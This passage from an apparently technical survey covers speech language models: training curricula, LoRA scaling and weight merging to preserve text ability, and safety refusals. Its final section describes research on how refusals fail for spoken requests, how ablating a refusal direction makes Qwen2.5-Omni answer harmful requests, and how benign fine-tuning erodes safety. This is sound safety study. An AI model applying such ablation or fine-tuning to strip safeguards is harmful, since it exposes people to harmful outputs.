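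In these models, the frozen or bypassed weights guarantee that the model keeps its abilities on typed text. Training on the backbone's own answers doesn't guarantee that, but it helps the model use those abilities on speech and reduces the damage when the weights do change. The LoRA rows above are evidence of this, and so is TextPro-SLM, which did much better on ordinary questions when its training included the original model's answers.

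### What the text model can't teach

A speech model that imitates its text backbone also reproduces the backbone's faults. Llama 3 will give reasons why almost any text is funny or sarcastic, even when the text is plainly serious, and DiVA answered "yes" more than 90 percent of the time when asked about humor or sarcasm. Llama 3 also tends to write Chinese and Japanese in Latin letters, so DiVA translated badly into both. AudioChatLlama can't translate into a language that Llama-2-chat doesn't support.

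Training on the text model's own answers doesn't fix speech recognition errors either. When asked aloud about the historian Joseph Scaliger, AudioChatLlama described the economist Joseph Schumpeter, while a pipeline with a correct transcript described Scaliger.

The descriptions limit what the model can learn about sound. In *AzeroS* (2026), a model aligned only with the words did poorly at recognizing gender, age and emotion, and improved substantially once the descriptions included them. DeSTA2.5-Audio did worse than a plain pipeline on groups of tasks involving prosody and hearing disorders, probably because its training data rarely described the relevant features. Adding labels helps only with qualities that somebody has annotated. A slight tremor or an ironic pause may have no label, and Lu's team acknowledges that text can't capture every acoustic nuance.

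A speech model can also learn to invent details that are missing from a clip's description. If a prompt asks how noisy a recording is and the description doesn't include that, the backbone may guess, and training then rewards the speech model for repeating the guess. DeSTA2.5-Audio drew its prompts at random from a fixed pool without checking whether the description contained the answers. For ALARM, a separate language model wrote 20 prompts for each clip and discarded those that couldn't be answered from the description.

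## The order of training stages

Most developers of speech language models follow a staged curriculum, which changes the data or the trainable parts of the model partway through training. They have to decide which parts to train at each stage, which tasks to teach first, and whether the model should learn to follow instructions before or after it learns speech. The evidence that such a curriculum helps a model learn to understand speech is much stronger than the evidence that it protects against forgetting.

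### Why the adapter usually goes first

A new modality adapter starts with random weights, so its output means nothing to the backbone. Suppose the backbone can change from the first step and has to transcribe a recording through this adapter. It can only guess, and training then changes its weights to reduce the resulting errors. For a layer that computes $y = Wx$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta\,x^\top,$$

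where $x$ is the incoming vector and $\delta$ measures how the error changes with the layer's output. Bad guesses tend to make $\delta$ large, while $x$ is still noise. The backbone therefore learns to respond to arbitrary vectors that the adapter will stop producing once it improves. The change also affects typed prompts to the extent that their vectors point along $x$. If the adapter trains alone first, it can find vectors that the backbone already understands, and the backbone should need less change later.

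*SpeechVerse* (Das, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct evidence for this. When the researchers trained a new adapter and new LoRA weights together on varied speech tasks, the gradients often exploded (grew out of control) and the model learned poorly. They don't report how often this happened or whether it harmed the model's text abilities.

Training the adapter first isn't essential, however. Peng and colleagues trained VoiceTextBlender's randomly initialized adapter, encoder and LoRA weights together from the start, with text in the training mixture, and the model kept nearly all of its backbone's text ability. They argue that staged training requires a lot of tuning to decide when to introduce each component and task.

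The Qwen team used to train the encoder and adapter together while keeping the language model frozen. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) explains that the team stopped because the encoder might learn to compensate for the frozen model's limitations and get worse at perception. The team now trains the adapter first and then the encoder.

### LTU, SpeechVerse and SALMONN

Three early models show how much these plans vary.

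| Model | Stage | Parts trained | Training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTU | 1 | Adapter | Naming and describing sounds |
| | 2 | Adapter, encoder, LoRA | Naming and describing sounds |
| | 3 | Adapter, encoder, LoRA | All questions with fixed-format answers |
| | 4 | Adapter, encoder, LoRA | Fixed-format and open-ended questions |
| SpeechVerse | 1 | Adapter | Speech recognition |
| | 2 | Adapter, LoRA | Speech recognition, then other speech tasks as well |
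| SALMONN | 1 | Adapter, LoRA | Speech recognition and audio captioning |
| | 2 | Adapter, LoRA | Twelve speech, sound and music tasks |
| | 3 | Adapter, LoRA | Twelve stories |

*Listen, Think, and Understand* (Gong, Luo and colleagues, 2023) introduced LTU, a model that answers questions about everyday sounds, and found that open-ended questions were too hard at the start of training. A language model can write a plausible answer about a clip's mood without using the audio. When it has to name the sound, a wrong label brings a large penalty, so it has to learn to use the audio. Trained in four stages, with open-ended questions introduced later, LTU averaged 50.3 on eight sound classification tests. It averaged 23.0 when trained for the same number of steps without the stages.

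SpeechVerse starts with recognition because transcription gives the adapter a narrow task in which the right answer closely follows the sound. The LoRA weights added in the second stage also train on recognition alone at first. Das and colleagues expected the frozen weights and LoRA to prevent forgetting, but all eleven of their main evaluation tasks use recordings, so those tasks don't measure whether the model kept its text abilities.

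In *SALMONN*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the adapter together with LoRA from the first stage, on about 2,000 hours of transcribed speech and at least 2,800 hours of captioned sound. The second stage used about 4,400 hours and 2.3 million examples. After the second stage, the model was good at the tasks it had been trained on but could do almost nothing else with a recording.

### Activation tuning

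Tang and colleagues call this problem task overfitting. Asked to answer a spoken question or write a story about a clip, SALMONN often transcribed or captioned the clip instead. They explain it with Bayes' rule. For audio $X$, instruction $I$ and response $Y$,

$$P(Y\mid X,I) = \frac{P(Y\mid X)\,P(I\mid Y,X)}{P(I\mid X)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every response, so the other two terms determine which response is most likely. $P(Y\mid X)$ represents the model's habit, meaning what it tends to write about a recording whatever the instruction. Suppose this habit makes a transcript a million times as likely as a particular story. If the instruction "write a story" fits the story a thousand times better than it fits the transcript, the transcript is still a thousand times as likely as the story.

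Only the adapter and LoRA had changed during training, so the team tried weakening LoRA. When they cut its scaling factor from 4 to about 2, the model suddenly began to answer questions and write stories, but it got considerably worse at the tasks it had trained on. They therefore used the weakened model only to produce training data, which consisted of twelve stories based on audio clips. In the last stage, called activation tuning, they returned LoRA to full strength and trained the model on these stories for twelve steps, one story at a time.

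| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Word errors, clean read speech | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Word errors, more varied speech | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Word errors, overlapping speakers | 20.7 | 23.0 |
| Spoken questions not simply transcribed | 29 | 98 |
| Spoken questions answered correctly | 19 | 41 |
| Story requests followed | 0 | 100 |
| Spoken questions about background sounds, attempted | 4 | 73 |
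| Spoken questions about background sounds, answered correctly | 2 | 50 |

The gains on spoken questions are better evidence than the story result, which counted any response of at least 50 words as following the request. The model had trained only on stories, and twelve examples could hardly have taught it to answer general questions. It must have kept much of that ability but been unable to use it before this training.

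Training on long transcripts didn't help, which suggests that long examples alone weren't enough. Training on question-and-answer pairs with long answers did help, but 4.6 percent of the resulting model's responses were repetitive, compared with 0.1 percent after training on stories. Training LoRA on stories with text prompts and no audio had almost no effect, and the model still followed only 3 percent of story requests about recordings.

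Even after activation tuning, SALMONN answered only 41 percent of the spoken questions correctly, compared with 77 percent for a pipeline of Whisper and Vicuna, SALMONN's backbone. Tang and colleagues suggest that LoRA may have made the backbone forget some common knowledge. But they didn't test SALMONN on typed versions of the questions, so it may instead have kept the knowledge and had trouble using it when the questions were spoken.

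### Mixing speech in early

All three of these models were built by adding sound to a finished text model. A developer can instead mix text, speech and images during pre-training, while the model is still acquiring its general abilities. The Qwen team tested whether this harms text by training a text-only model, a vision model and a multimodal "Omni" model, each with 30 billion parameters. The Omni model used the same text and image data as the others, plus audio and video with sound. The team also matched the learning rate schedules, the batch sizes and the number of passes through each kind of data.

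| Written test | Text-only model (%) | Omni model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 81.24 | 81.69 |
| Graduate-level knowledge (SuperGPQA) | 38.24 | 40.14 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 90.83 | 91.36 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 60.84 | 60.42 |
| Programming (EvalPlus) | 69.70 | 73.96 |
| Programming in several languages (MultiPL-E) | 65.75 | 64.79 |

These rows include the Omni model's largest gain and largest loss. Over all 13 written tests, the Omni model averaged 71.1 percent and the text-only model averaged 70.4 percent. The team concludes that early mixing causes no loss of language ability, but it also saw no measurable gain in language from adding images or sound.

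This is strong evidence that a model can learn from audio without getting worse at text, at least at this size. The team didn't train a third version that received the same audio after its text, so the result isn't evidence that early mixing beats late mixing. It is also unclear how early the mixing happened. The team describes it as part of the early stage of text pre-training, but Qwen3-Omni's language component started from the weights of Qwen3, an existing text model. In Qwen3-Omni's first stage, the team trained only the encoders and adapters. The team then unfroze everything for a stage of about 2 trillion tokens, a quarter of them text, and finished with a stage of longer inputs.

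The finished chat models are less evenly matched than the base models. Qwen3-Omni's instruction-tuned version scored lower than the corresponding text model on 10 of 11 written tests. It scored 76.0 percent on logic puzzles, compared with 90.0 for the text model, and 81.0 on IFEval, compared with 84.7. It did better on a mathematics competition, with 65.0 compared with 61.3. The Qwen team calls the two models' text abilities "on par", which overstates how close these scores are. Because the base models were evenly matched, the loss may have come from later training, but the team didn't match that training between the chat models.

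The Qwen team kept the same three-stage order for the successor, Qwen3.5-Omni. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* says the main stage grew to about 4 trillion tokens, while the share of text fell to about a fifth and audio rose to nearly half. The larger version scored below its text counterpart on 12 of 14 written tests, but usually by less than 3 points. The biggest drop was from 62.0 to 57.0, on a test of reasoning over long documents. On a hard test of instruction following, it scored 1.5 points higher than its text counterpart. The team credits this gain to later training that used the model's answers to typed prompts as targets for spoken ones, and to reinforcement learning on conversations. These results cover only finished models, so they don't repeat the controlled comparison.

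### Instruction tuning before or after speech

Training a chat model on speech can weaken its ability to follow instructions. A developer can avoid this risk by teaching a base model speech first and adding instruction following afterward, but then has to supply the instruction training. Qwen2-Audio was trained this way and scored far below Qwen-7B-Chat on Speech-IFEval.

In *TASTE2*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried both orders with Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one version from the chat model, first on about 40,600 hours of speech and then on spoken dialogue. For the other, they trained the base model on the same speech, then added part of the difference between the chat and base models' weights. This gave it instruction following without training on new examples. Finally, they trained it on the same dialogue.

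On spoken LLaMA Questions, the version that learned speech first scored 56.3 percent and the one that started from the chat model scored 53.0 percent. The chat model scored 57.3 percent on the written questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that much of the remaining loss comes from how a model learns to follow instructions rather than from speech training. Their evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because the two versions differ by only ten correct answers out of 300 and the method changed along with the order. The team also didn't test either version on typed prompts.

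The version that learned speech first was also worse at some expressive speech. When asked to sound angry, it averaged 1.33 out of 5 from human listeners, compared with 3.33 for the other version. It was better at speaking fast on request, averaging 4.15 against 3.53. The test had only four items for anger and ten for speed.

### Does order itself protect text ability?

None of these comparisons shows that the order of training stages prevents forgetting, because none of them changes only the order and then tests the model on typed prompts.

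| Comparison | What else changed or was missing | Typed prompts tested? |
|---|---|---|
| LTU with and without its curriculum | Probably the mix of questions | No |
| VoiceTextBlender's speech-only runs, with LoRA delayed or present from the start | Far fewer LoRA updates in the delayed run | Yes |
| SALMONN before and after activation tuning | Extra training examples | No |
| Qwen3-Omni's base model and the text-only model | One had no audio at any stage | Yes |
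| TASTE2's two versions | How the model acquired instruction following | No |

Even LTU's 27-point gain on sounds may not come from the order of the stages alone. The early stages repeat the fixed-format questions, so these questions make up about 70 percent of the examples across the curriculum. If the run without stages sampled evenly from the full dataset, fixed-format questions made up only about a third of its examples.

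A difference in the number of updates can be just as misleading. When Gong and colleagues stopped training LTU before the open-ended stage, its average on sound classification was 37.1, 13 points below the full model. When they instead kept training on fixed-format questions until the number of steps matched the full model's, the average reached 47.3, so most of the last stage's apparent benefit came from the additional steps.

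LTU also provides the best evidence about how training affects text abilities. Gong and colleagues varied the learning rate and which parts of the model they trained, then measured how often the model followed instructions in written prompts.

| Training setup | Written instructions followed (%) | Sound classification |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone, no LoRA | 88.1 | 38.3 |
| LoRA (the standard setup) | 87.6 | 50.3 |
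| LoRA, with the audio branch frozen | 72.5 | 33.7 |
| All backbone weights, lower learning rate | 53.5 | 51.3 |
| All backbone weights, standard learning rate | 35.0 | 50.4 |

Assuming these runs all kept the four stages, the curriculum didn't protect the backbone when all its weights could change. Lowering the learning rate to a fifth recovered 18.5 points, and LoRA recovered far more. Freezing the audio branch made LTU worse at both text and sound, perhaps because LoRA then had to do more of the adapting. Adding a stage before LTU's normal training to align the adapter with text didn't clearly improve its performance on text or sound.

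Other models trained in stages lost much of their text ability. LTU-AS, the version of LTU that also handles speech, had three training stages and didn't train LoRA until the second. *Joint Audio and Speech Understanding* (2023) describes this as a way to stabilize training, but LTU-AS still had the worst forgetting rate in Speech-IFEval. VoiceTextBlender's delayed-LoRA run also lost much of its text ability. Hsiao and colleagues tested only one order of stages, so we can't tell whether moving the speech-synthesis stage, where their model's accuracy on typed input fell most, would have helped.

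A fair test would train two copies of a model on the same examples in the same proportions, with the same learning rates and number of updates for each part. One copy would train on the examples in stages and the other on the same examples shuffled. Both would then take the same typed tests. If the examples included text, the developer would also have to decide where to put it in the staged version, which could affect the results a good deal.

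A model tends to do best at whatever it was trained on last. Audex regained its instruction following through text-only reinforcement learning after its audio training. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar benefit for models that already handle text, images and sound. Further training on text alone improved their reasoning across all these kinds of input but made their perception worse. The paper proposes finishing with a smaller amount of audio-visual training, which maintains perception and keeps most of the gain in reasoning.

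## Merging speech-tuned weights with the original text model

A developer whose speech model has already lost text ability can try to recover some of it without further training by merging, which combines the weights of two or more trained models arithmetically. The merged model is no larger than the original. In the simplest case, the developer averages the backbone's weights from before and after speech adaptation.

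### Interpolation is the same as LoRA scaling

Let $W_0$ be a weight matrix in the original text model and $W_1$ the same matrix after speech adaptation. Interpolation picks a point on the straight line between them:

$$W = W_0 + \lambda\,(W_1 - W_0), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Linear interpolation between the two models' weights gives the original text model at $\lambda = 0$ and the speech-tuned model at $\lambda = 1$. If speech training moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.30, setting $\lambda = 0.5$ puts it at 0.25.

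With LoRA, the trained matrix is $W_1 = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\lambda\alpha}{r}BA,$$

so interpolating is the same as replacing $\alpha$ with $\lambda\alpha$. SALMONN's developers trained it at $\alpha = 32$. Running it at $\alpha = 16$ therefore means $\lambda = 0.5$, and running it at $\alpha = 4$ means $\lambda = 0.125$.

Merging applies only to the weights LoRA corrects. The speech encoder and adapter have no counterpart in the text model, so merging leaves them unchanged. Since a developer can switch off the LoRA correction for typed prompts, merging is useful mainly when the prompt contains speech, or when the developer has trained all the weights and wants one model for every kind of input.

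### What SALMONN gained and lost

Tang's team had used a weakened SALMONN to write the stories for activation tuning. Lu and colleagues later reran Speech-IFEval on SALMONN at several values of $\alpha$. The last column covers general questions about speech from MMAU, an existing benchmark.

| $\alpha$ | $\lambda$ | Instructions followed (%) | Word errors (%) | Emotion recognized (%) | Gender recognized (%) | Speech questions (%) |
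|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 36.9 | 2.6 | 33.0 | 72.5 | 32.1 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 64.3 | 4.9 | 31.5 | 14.5 | 38.7 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 68.1 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 1.5 | 34.8 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 65.9 | 13.4 | 19.5 | 0.0 | 30.3 |

Halving the correction brought most of the gain in instruction following. Going down to $\alpha = 4$ added only 4 more points and more than doubled the word errors. (Hsiao's team gave the original model only 2 percent of the weight in its simple average, which may be why it recovered so little.)

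SALMONN could probably still recognize a speaker's gender when its accuracy on that task fell to zero at $\alpha = 1$. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a score of zero suggests that the model had stopped naming a gender at all. When Lu's team added an unrelated formatting request to the question, accuracy rose to 33 percent.

When a transcription prompt also included a formatting request, SALMONN got 18.5 percent of words wrong with LoRA at full strength and 8.8 percent at half strength. With a plain transcription request, weakening LoRA made SALMONN less accurate.

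Even at $\alpha = 1$, SALMONN followed instructions less often than its backbone, Vicuna, which scored 74.1 percent. Lu and colleagues print both 65.86 and 64.86 as SALMONN's score at this setting, but 64.86 is probably a misprint, because the average over the three kinds of task is 65.86.

The difference in input is a more likely cause of this 8-point gap than forgetting, which is very unlikely because only 3 percent of the LoRA correction remains and the weights are almost Vicuna's own. SALMONN still received vectors from its adapter, while Vicuna received text. The adapter was trained alongside the full-strength correction, so its vectors may not work well with Vicuna's original weights. This mismatch could also explain why the score fell between $\alpha = 4$ and $\alpha = 1$, though a change of 2 points may be chance. A run at $\alpha = 0$ would settle the question, because any remaining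 gap would have to come from the input.

### A similar case with animal sounds

*Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models* (Marincione, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to NatureLM-audio, which identifies animals from recordings. NatureLM-audio's developers had trained a LoRA adapter on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for about 2 million steps.

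NatureLM-audio was right 60 to 80 percent of the time when asked for either the common or the scientific name of a species. Its accuracy fell to 6 percent on marine mammals and 12 percent on birds when it was asked for both at once. For example, it could give either name for a walrus, but when asked for both, it gave the scientific name and a remark about male courtship.

At $\lambda = 0.7$, accuracy on the double request rose to 45 percent for marine mammals and 63 percent for birds. Below $\lambda = 0.5$, it fell sharply again as the model lost its knowledge of animal sounds. Accuracy on the single-name prompts, however, fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased.

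The team also tested species from families absent from the training data, with 40 possible names listed in the prompt. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.09 to 0.28 at $\lambda = 0.4$. In a simpler version with only two names, the unmerged model rarely confused the two species but often gave a name that wasn't on the list. Those answers disappeared as $\lambda$ fell. The model could therefore already distinguish the sounds, and merging mainly helped it follow the prompt. The best $\lambda$ differed between the two tasks, so a developer would have to choose $\lambda$ for the intended use.

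### Why averaging can work

The argument for merging depends on the two models having similar weights. Speech training starts from the text model's weights and may not move them very far. If the error changes smoothly over that distance, the points on the straight line between the two models should work too. Researchers call this property linear mode connectivity.

A simple calculation shows why a point on that line could be better than either end. Suppose the error on text grows with the square of the distance from the original model, and the error on speech with the square of the distance from the speech model. If speech training added $T$ to the text error, and returning to the original weights would add $S$ to the speech error, the added errors at $\lambda$ are

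$$\lambda^2\,T \quad\text{and}\quad (1-\lambda)^2\,S.$$

Merging at the midpoint between the original and speech-tuned weights undoes three quarters of the damage to text and keeps three quarters of the improvement in speech.

SALMONN partly fits this pattern. It scored 37 points below Vicuna on instruction following at full strength and 10 points below at half strength, about a quarter of the gap. At this midpoint, word errors had risen only about a fifth as much as at $\alpha = 1$. But gender recognition accuracy had already fallen by 80 percent, so some abilities decline much faster than the calculation predicts.

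NatureLM-audio's accuracy on familiar prompts changed gradually between the original and fine-tuned weights, with no collapse in the middle, which supports the assumption of a smooth path. Its long training evidently hadn't moved the weights too far for merging to work.

The evidence from text models is less encouraging. Harmon and colleagues found that merging doesn't reliably reduce forgetting, although *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* states that it usually leaves a model's original knowledge intact. They merged three specialized text models with their earlier checkpoints, using both straight-line interpolation and interpolation along an arc. Even a small share of the earlier weights worsened the performance of a programming model and severely worsened that of the reasoning model OpenThinker3-7B. Another reasoning model, OpenThinker-7B, improved slightly overall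 but got a moderate number of questions wrong that it had answered correctly before merging.

Those failures contradict the assumption that weights interpolated between the two models work well, and they show that a shared starting point doesn't guarantee a good merge. Harmon's team hypothesizes that training had moved the weights further than in most successful merges. The team also notes that it merged just two checkpoints, while earlier work often merged eight or more. A developer can check a merge with little effort by testing several values of $\lambda$ on both typed and spoken prompts.

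### Adding instruction following to a speech-trained base model

Merging can also add an ability that the speech model never had. *Unlocking Speech-Text Compositional Powers* describes SpeechCombine, which starts from a base model with no instruction tuning. The team trained this base model on speech, then added the difference between the chat and base versions of the text model:

$$\theta_{\text{SC}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{speech}}-\theta_{\text{base}}) + (\theta_{\text{chat}}-\theta_{\text{base}}), \qquad \lambda = 0.85.$$

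Two of the base terms cancel, which leaves $\theta_{\text{chat}} + \lambda(\theta_{\text{speech}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$. SpeechCombine is therefore the ordinary chat model plus 85 percent of the weight change from training the base model on speech, and it needed no spoken instruction data.

The team trained a LoRA correction for Qwen3-8B on about 30,000 hours of speech, mostly audiobooks. The training data paired each sentence's transcript with tokens for the pitch, length and energy of each word. Many sentences also had a caption describing the delivery, such as which word the speaker stressed. When a user speaks to the finished model, Whisper supplies the transcript and the speech tokens add only the delivery, so the backbone receives the words as text, as it would in a pipeline.

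The table compares SpeechCombine with three systems the team built from the same text models, and with Fun-Audio-Chat, which Alibaba trained on millions of hours of audio. All questions were spoken. The first three columns show accuracy in percent, and the last two show scores out of 100 for finding stressed words and speaking with a requested emotion.

| System | Elementary science | School mathematics | Truthfulness | Finding stressed words | Emotional speech |
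|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper and chat model | 83.3 | 94.6 | 71.1 | 19.9 | 5.1 |
| Chat model trained on the same speech | 78.5 | 87.1 | 42.1 | 2.5 | 24.2 |
| Base model trained on the same speech, then on spoken instructions | 80.2 | 87.3 | 42.6 | 2.6 | 24.2 |
| SpeechCombine | 86.6 | 90.0 | 60.1 | 60.8 | 45.4 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 83.5 | 88.3 | 61.3 | 28.8 | 39.3 |

SpeechCombine beat both of the other models trained on the same speech on every measure. The team says it matches or beats the pipeline on text-oriented tasks, but it did so on only three of the six tests. It scored 11 points lower than the pipeline on truthfulness, and 5 points lower on both mathematics and a test of logic. These scores don't strictly measure forgetting, because the team didn't test entirely typed prompts.

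The result for stressed words depended on more than merging. The team made SpeechCombine begin its reasoning with "Based on the prosody", because otherwise it tended to guess from the words. Over 15,000 hours of the training data also contained information about stress, and removing the captions cut the score to 0.4. The captions had thus taught the model about stress, and merging helped it use that knowledge on request. With worked examples in the prompt instead of the chat difference, the model scored 40.4, compared with 53.1 for SpeechCombine without extended reasoning.

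On a test of emotion understanding, SpeechCombine scored 52.7 percent, below the pipeline's 55.4 percent, even though the pipeline's text model received only a transcript. The team attributes the lower score to a shortage of training data, since only about 100 hours had captions that mentioned emotion.

Raising $\lambda$ improved some abilities at the expense of others, but this trade-off did not hold for every ability. Accuracy on elementary science fell from 89.9 percent at $\lambda = 0.6$ to 86.6 percent at 0.85, while the score for stressed words peaked at 0.9. Emotion understanding fell from 62.0 percent at $\lambda = 0.8$ to 29.9 percent at 1.0, so keeping a larger share of the speech change can also make a model worse at a speech task.

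The team argues that speech training has to start from the base model for this method to work. The comparison in the table doesn't isolate that choice, because the chat model trained on speech kept all of the weight change from its speech training, while SpeechCombine kept 85 percent. Scaling the chat model's change to 85 percent as well would be a fairer test.

Adding the chat difference also didn't restore all of the chat model's behavior. Ordinary speech training data lacks the marker that ends an answer, so the merged model no longer reliably produced the marker. The team therefore inserted it at random into the training text and restricted which tokens the finished model could generate at certain points.

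The method transferred to other text models, though with lower scores. SpeechCombine scored 72.5 percent on elementary science when built from Olmo 3 7B and 62.9 percent when built from Llama 3.1 8B. The team attributes the lower scores to weaker text models but doesn't list those models' own scores beside the merged ones, so it is hard to tell how much of their ability the merge preserved.

### TIES, DARE and merging between stages

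Some methods discard part of a weight change before adding the rest to the original model. TIES keeps only the largest changes. When it combines several models, it also chooses whether each weight should increase or decrease and ignores changes in the opposite direction. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges those that remain, so that the average change stays the same.

Suppose training changed four weights by 0.8, −0.6, 0.1 and −0.05. If TIES keeps half the changes, it leaves 0.8, −0.6, 0 and 0. If DARE drops half, it might leave 0, −1.2, 0.2 and 0.

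Chen and colleagues used the trimming step of TIES for the version of TASTE2 that learned speech before instruction following. They took the difference between the weights of the chat and base models, kept only the largest 30 percent of its entries, and added half of the trimmed difference to the speech-trained weights.

This version handled interruptions better than the one that started from the chat model. GPT-4o rated its replies after an interruption at 3.28 out of 5, compared with 2.86 for the other version. But it started talking during 39 percent of users' natural pauses, compared with 32 percent for the other version. Chen's team didn't compare trimming the difference with adding all of it, so the effect of trimming is unknown.

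A developer can also merge partway through training. *Fun-Audio-Chat Technical Report* (2025) describes a first stage that trains all the backbone's weights at a high learning rate. The Alibaba team then averages the result equally with the original text model and continues training at a tenth of that learning rate. This second stage can restore speech skills that the averaging weakened. The team says the procedure greatly reduces forgetting, but its benchmark tables compare the finished models with other developers' models, not with a version trained without the merge.

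It is also unclear whether the more elaborate methods work better than a plain average. *Rare Word Recognition and Translation Without Fine-Tuning via Task Vector* (2025) trained Whisper to translate rare words, which destroyed its ability to transcribe Chinese. Merging restored some of that ability, and TIES gave fewer character errors than DARE or plain averaging on most of the test sets. In the safety experiment below, however, a plain weighted average did better than DARE.

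### Restoring refusals in text models

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tested whether merging could restore refusals in text models. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with LoRA on doctor-patient conversations, then merged it with the original. They used two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HEx-PHI, to measure the harmful compliance rate, which is the share of these requests that a model answers.

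| Version | Medical score | Harmful compliance, AdvBench (%) | Harmful compliance, HEx-PHI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0 | 1.2 |
| After medical training | 0.57 | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| Linear interpolation | 0.57 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Interpolation along an arc | 0.58 | 5.8 | 24.3 |
| DARE | 0.58 | 5.6 | 23.4 |

Linear interpolation removed nearly all of the added harmful compliance without lowering the medical score. That score only measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, so it may not reflect errors that matter to a patient. The team chose $\lambda$ for each method by performance on the medical task, without using safety data. The best values were around 0.5 to 0.6, and harmful compliance rose at higher values.

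The benefit varied between models. On AdvBench, medical training left Llama 3.1 8B with a rate of 4.2 percent, and merging reduced it to 0.3 percent, below the original model's 2.7 percent. For the smaller Gemma 2B, the rate barely changed, from 4.8 to 4.6 percent.

These experiments used only text. Merging leaves the speech encoder and adapter unchanged, so the merged model could again refuse typed requests but still answer the same requests when spoken.

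## Keeping refusals and other safety behavior

A speech model can fail to refuse harmful requests for three reasons. Training on speech may have weakened its refusals of typed requests, which is forgetting in the strict sense. The model may still refuse typed requests but answer the same requests in speech, because its safety training on text never carried over. Or it may refuse both typed and spoken requests at first, then stop refusing after a developer fine-tunes the finished voice model for a new task.

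In the VoiceBench results, refusals mostly fail to carry over from text to speech. Chen and colleagues gave each model 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, both as text and as speech. The table lists the refusal rates and the accuracy on MMSU, the four-option knowledge test, all in percent.

| Model | Refusals, typed | Refusals, spoken | Knowledge, typed | Knowledge, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
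| DiVA | 99.2 | 98.3 | 63.3 | 25.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 96.7 | 96.7 | 45.0 | 35.7 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 98.5 | 11.4 | 59.0 | 25.9 |
| VITA | 95.2 | 26.7 | 64.5 | 25.7 |
| Mini-Omni | 86.4 | 37.1 | 26.7 | 24.7 |

Knowledge scores are a poor guide to whether a speech model will refuse harmful requests, because every question in a knowledge test has an answer the model should give. DiVA and LLaMA-Omni did equally badly on spoken knowledge questions, but DiVA refused nearly every harmful spoken request and LLaMA-Omni refused only about one in nine. Typed knowledge scores are no better a guide, since VITA scored slightly higher than DiVA but refused less often.

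Refusal rates can also be misleading. VoiceBench identifies refusals by stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a harmless reply to a misheard request counts as a failure to refuse. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) avoids this by checking that the model understood each request before rating its response on a four-level scale from refusal to harmful answer.

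### How refusals carry over to speech

A speech model inherits its refusals from a backbone that learned them from text. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested whether spoken requests depend on the same internal mechanism. They turned 588 harmful requests into synthetic speech and paired each with a harmless request on the same subject. At each layer they subtracted the average hidden state for harmless prompts, $\mu_B$, from the average for harmful ones, $\mu_H$:

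$$r = \frac{\mu_H-\mu_B}{\lVert \mu_H-\mu_B\rVert}.$$

The result is a direction of length 1 that separates the two groups. Foo and Lee removed this direction from the hidden states, one layer at a time, and measured the effect on the first word of the response. Their refusal margin is positive when the model scores words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", higher than words that open an answer, such as "Sure".

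In Qwen2.5-Omni, the margin for harmful spoken requests averaged 6.85. Removing the direction at layer 16 of 28 lowered the margin by 7.10, so that on average the model slightly favored answering. Removing the corresponding direction where speech enters the backbone lowered it by only 0.013. A direction calculated from typed prompts had 99 percent as much effect on spoken requests as one calculated from speech. Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals of speech therefore seem to rely largely on what the text model had already learned.

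Foo and Lee's harmless prompts came from templates, so the direction partly reflects their wording. With naturally written harmless questions, the drop at layer 16 shrank to 1.79. The margin also covers only the first word. Removing the direction turned 75 percent of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers but none of DeSTA2.5-Audio's, so refusal can't depend on this direction alone.

Models also differ widely in how well their refusals carry over from text to speech. Voxtral-Mini refused 60 percent of these spoken requests, DeSTA2.5-Audio refused 87 percent, and Qwen2.5-Omni refused all of them. LLaMA-Omni refused almost none, so Foo and Lee left it out of the analysis. Their experiment can't explain why LLaMA-Omni refuses requests in text but not in speech.

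In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used text to strengthen refusals of harmful spoken requests. They added the written sentence "I cannot assist with that" to these requests and recorded how the hidden states changed. They then removed the part of that change shared with harmless questions and added the rest to Qwen2-Audio's hidden states as it ran, which cut its harmful compliance rate from 51.6 to 10.8 percent.

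Two signals the team derived from speech instead raised the rate, to 84.0 and 90.8 percent. Lin and colleagues conclude that a model's internal response to speech is unsuitable for this purpose. But one signal moved harmful requests toward harmless ones, which could make a model more willing to answer. The other pointed from answered requests toward refused ones, so its failure is better evidence for their conclusion.

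### Refusals lost in later fine-tuning

Developers often adapt a finished voice model to their own recordings. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) tested how this affects refusals when the recordings are harmless. They fine-tuned Kimi-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 on spoken factual questions, such as when the polio vaccine was developed. They kept the audio encoders frozen and trained the backbones only through LoRA.

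The table shows the harmful compliance rate on spoken AdvBench requests before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on random shares of a set of about 6,000 questions. All figures are percentages.

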